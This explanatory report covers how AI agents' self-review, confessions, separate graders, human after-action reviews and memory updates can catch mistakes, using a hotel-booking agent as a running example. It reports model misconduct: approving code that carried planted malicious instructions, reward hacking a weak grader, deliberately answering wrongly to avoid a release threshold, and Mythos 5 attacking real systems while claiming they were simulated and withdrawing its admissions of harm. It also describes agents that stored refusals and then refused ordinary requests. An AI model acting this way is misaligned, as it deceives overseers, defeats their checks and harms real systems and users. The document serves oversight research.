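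Khullar and colleagues measured how often a working software patch would get a higher rating than a faulty one. The figure was 99% in a new conversation, 92% when the model rated its own earlier output, and 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. The models mostly inflated the ratings of faulty patches. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions planted in the files.

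The bias arose when the action sat in the model's own side of the conversation. Telling a model that it wrote something did not cause the bias by itself, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. A simple remedy is for the harness to open a new session and present the action there.

The bias was strongest when models rated actions they had just generated, and much weaker for examples written by others. A company that tests its agent's self-review on a fixed set of examples will therefore overestimate how well the review works in use.

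### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to make self-reports more accurate by rewarding them separately from the model's answers. In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking first answered a request as usual. When prompted, it then wrote a confession in which it listed the instructions it should have followed, judged whether it had followed each one, and noted anything it was unsure about. A second model scored the confession for honesty alone, and the confession did not affect the reward for the answer.

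*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that cheats on a task might still confess. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, tricking the grader is more likely to earn the reward. In the confession, it could try to trick the grader again and would have the same 50% chance. But if it shows exactly how it cheated, the grader can easily verify this, so an honest confession has a more than 50% chance of being rewarded.

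One experiment supports the idea. OpenAI trained a model to write sentences of set lengths, using a weak grader that counted words badly. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words, and the grader became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure.

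Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of runs. This is a share of all runs, including those where the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in 20% of runs, it would have left 22% of its failures unconfessed, and if it misbehaved in 50%, about 9%.

Most missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the model didn't recognise its own mistake. Barak and colleagues found that a newer version of the training made confessions more complete in most tests but apparently worse in one, where the model deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid a threshold that would have blocked its release. It often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain why. They also note that a model may answer questions honestly without mentioning problems nobody thought to ask about.

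Confession training changes the same weights the model uses for its tasks, so it could in theory make the model worse at them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting honest reporting in an add-on to the weights, which stays off while the model does its task.

A travel company could use a confession to find out that its booking agent never confirmed a payment, but not that the hotel cancelled the room two days later. It's also unclear how well the method works with current agents, since OpenAI describes it as a small proof of concept.

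### A second model as grader

A separate grader can judge the work without reading the agent's justification for it. Anthropic sells a version of this called "outcomes" for its Managed Agents. The operator writes criteria for a good result, and a grader with its own context compares the work against them. If the work falls short, the grader identifies what has to change and the agent tries again.

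In Anthropic's tests, the outcomes feature raised task success over a standard prompting loop by 10 percentage points at best, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks it used. It also doesn't say how much of the gain came from the written criteria and the extra attempts, so the gain can't be credited to the grader alone.

The evidence is stronger for keeping the agent's reasoning away from the reviewer. In one of the cybersecurity tests where Anthropic's models reached real systems by mistake, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the test, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in its reasoning about 1% of the time. The copies had the same weights, so the difference must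 have come from the context.

Anthropic also ran new monitors over its models' written reasoning from these incidents. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. But reasoning can also reveal a plan that isn't visible in the actions alone. An operator could have one grader judge the actions before another reads the reasoning.

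A grader that sees only the finished work can't check whether the agent opened all the files, since a review of half of them may read just as well. It also needs the trace, the record of the agent's actions. Yang and colleagues built a checker that receives the agent's report and the trace, picks out each claim that the trace could confirm or refute, and looks for the evidence. On 419 reports it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that penalizes both missed faults and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower when it was given the same material and told only to find unfaithful claims, so a grader's accuracy depends heavily on instructions about what to look for.

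A grader that shares the agent's weights still has some biases in a new session. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured their own work even when they graded it against written criteria, especially work they recognised as theirs. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) rightly cautions that earlier studies often confused this bias with real differences in quality. A strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's because they are better.

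A reviewer that shares the agent's mistaken beliefs is a harder problem to fix than one that favours the agent. If the agent believes that "accepted" means the bank has paid, a second copy of it probably does too, however impartial it is. Using another company's model reduces this risk. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* used graders from two companies to decide whether agents had concealed their cheating, and counted a finding only when both agreed. Even so, two models may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues for verification that doesn't rely on model-written text. For the booking agent, this would mean asking the bank whether it has paid.

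### People as reviewers

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, adapted the Army's method for people who have to decide whether to rely on an AI system. Their participants watched an agent play a custom game in StarCraft II, a strategy game. After learning the rules and the agent's objectives, they repeated four steps, once for every three of its decisions:

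1. They predicted what should happen in the next rounds.
2. They watched and described what did happen.
3. They explained why, noted anything good, bad or interesting, and then saw the agent's own explanation.
4. They said what they would change. In the first of the two studies, they also said whether they would let the agent make this kind of decision for them.

Because participants committed to a prediction first, they couldn't later claim to have expected the result. They also formed their own explanation before seeing the agent's.

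Dodge and colleagues report that the process helped participants organise their thoughts and consider the agent from many angles. Participants given a more detailed type of explanation could also show that some of the agent's predictions were false. Both studies were qualitative, so they don't show that following these steps leads people to make better decisions about an agent. The game agent's explanations also came directly from the search it used to choose its moves, whereas a language model's account of its reasons is not guaranteed to match what it did.

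Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents shows what a thorough human review involves today. It covered seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Staff read the models' reasoning and actions, examined their internal activations, and questioned them at different points in the transcript. They also edited the evidence in a transcript and reran the model from that point to see whether its behaviour changed.

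The questioning showed that a model's answers about its actions can change depending on how it is questioned. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when told that its answer was a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time. In July, Anthropic had concluded that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It has since said that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's statements alone.

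Anthropic has a reputation to protect, which is a reason to involve an outside reviewer. It has given METR access to transcripts and permission to interview its staff, for an initial eight weeks. Few companies would arrange this for a small mistake such as a bad hotel booking. Even Anthropic's staff relied heavily on models to classify the material, because they could not check every result by hand.

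A travel company has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its agent makes 200 bookings a day and a person needs ten minutes to read each trace, reading a day's traces takes 33 hours. Suppose 20 bookings fail, and a model flags 90% of the failures and 5% of the successes. The person then needs four and a half hours to read the 27 flagged traces. To learn what the model overlooks, the person also has to read some unflagged traces chosen at random. This is slow, since reading ten a day will turn up one of the model's misses about every nine days.

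### Legal duties after a serious incident

The EU's AI Act will require some of this work for high-risk systems. Suppliers must follow a plan for collecting and analysing data on how their systems perform after release. They must also report serious incidents to national authorities. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

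The supplier must report the incident once it has established a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must normally do so within 15 days of learning of the incident, but the limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If an organisation using the system identifies a serious incident, it must inform the supplier immediately.

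The supplier must then investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. An agent that automatically rewrites its memory after a failure could break this rule, so the operator should save a copy of the memory store first.

These duties concern high-risk systems, so they will take practical effect on the same postponed dates as the logging duties, in December 2027 and August 2028. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

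### When a lesson may take effect

After a reviewer produces a lesson, the operator can apply it immediately, wait for a person to approve it, or test it and introduce it gradually. Anthropic's dreaming feature offers the first two options.

Immediate updates have speed in their favour. If the agent learns this morning that a hotel chain has changed its payment system, it can book correctly this afternoon. Approval delays good lessons as well as bad ones, and the cost of that delay can be compared with the harm it prevents. Suppose a good lesson saves 2 bookings a day and a bad one spoils 4. Four in five lessons are good. Approval takes 5 days, and without it a bad lesson goes unnoticed for 30 days. Then, for each lesson,

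cost of waiting = 0.8 × 2 × 5 = 8 bookings

harm prevented = 0.2 × 4 × 30 = 24 bookings

Approval is worthwhile here even if the reviewer catches only half of the bad lessons, because that still prevents the loss of 12 bookings. But if the company would notice and remove a bad lesson within 2 days, approval would prevent the loss of at most 1.6 bookings while causing the loss of 8. The case for automatic updates therefore depends on how soon the company sees outcomes.

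Approval also takes people's time. If the agent writes a lesson after each of 200 bookings a day, and a person spends three minutes on each lesson, the review takes ten hours. A hurried reviewer may start accepting everything, and approval then delays the lessons without protecting the company. Combining the week's lessons and removing duplicates before anyone reads them would help.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends the third arrangement. Its *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises operators to test every change on a set of representative tasks, then release it to users in stages. It warns that an agent that modifies itself based on noisy feedback can get worse, and that a bad automatic update reaches every agent in service. AWS sells tools for such tests, but the warning is consistent with the experiments in which agents learned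 to optimize for a rating.

Staged release is most valuable when outcomes arrive late. Suppose a new rule raises the failure rate from 10% to 20%, and failures take 30 days to appear. If all 200 daily bookings follow the rule, it will have caused about 600 extra failures by the time the first ones appear, compared with about 30 if only 5% of bookings follow it. But staged release also slows learning. Detecting a difference of this size reliably takes about 200 bookings, which means 20 days at ten a day, plus the wait for the outcomes.

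Rolling back a bad rule doesn't restore the bookings that failed or remove the lessons the agent drew while following it. Those lessons need a separate check, which is possible only if the store records when and how each one arose.

Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, argue that the process that writes memories should be separate from the one that admits them. Their framework checks a new memory for contradictions and controls who may see it. They acknowledge a trade-off between safety and speed, and the framework is a proposal without test results. It also lets memories fade, with a weight of

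w = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

where t is the time since the agent last retrieved the memory successfully, η sets how fast it fades and κ sets the shape of the curve. With η = 30 days and κ = 1, the weight falls to 37% after 30 days without use. This removes forgotten clutter, but a false rule that the agent retrieves for every booking would never fade. An expiry date set at approval would force someone to look at it again.

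An operator can require approval for some lessons and not others. A note that a traveller likes aisle seats can take effect at once, because a mistake would do little harm and the traveller will notice it. A lesson that removes a check or widens a permission should need a person's approval, since agents tend to remember permissions too broadly. Lessons that add a check are safer but can still do harm, as when the agents that stored refusals began to refuse ordinary requests.

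### What an agent may do when it finds harm

Suppose the booking agent checks a reservation and finds that the hotel has cancelled it. The agent could report the problem, fix it or investigate further. Each is a new action that permission to book a hotel doesn't automatically cover.

An agent needs the least authority to report to the traveller and the company. The report should separate what the agent observed ("the hotel cancelled at 14:10, and the bank refused the card") from what it suspects ("I may have entered the wrong address"). Writing to anyone else is riskier, because the message may reveal personal data or commit the company to a version of events. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic itself informed the police.

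An agent's repairs can make things worse. The traveller may have already found another room, so a second booking would leave them paying for two. After an accidental deletion, an agent could overwrite data that a rollback would have restored while trying to rebuild the database. The company can authorise some repairs in advance, such as rebooking at a similar price with free cancellation, and require the agent to ask before attempting any others.

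Even investigating may require the agent to open other customers' records or test a system without permission. An investigation can also reach the wrong conclusion. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model spent much of its early effort testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was a replica. It later corrected this conclusion and stopped its attack. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it continued the attack on most attempts, so it may have stopped the first time only by chance.

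The rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models support honesty about mistakes. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, and to take ownership of its mistakes and learn from them without excessive anxiety. It generally prefers that Claude raise concerns rather than take drastic action on its own initiative. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, tells agents to stay within an agreed scope and favour reversible steps. After a long task, they should report important side effects, especially irreversible ones.

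A written rule doesn't ensure that an agent will stop when it should. When Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm and investigators asked why it was continuing, it stopped or limited its actions in only 7% of cases. A reminder of the task's limits worked much better. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A harness that detects possible harm should therefore pause the agent and restate the task's limits immediately, since a warning from the start of the session may no longer have much effect.
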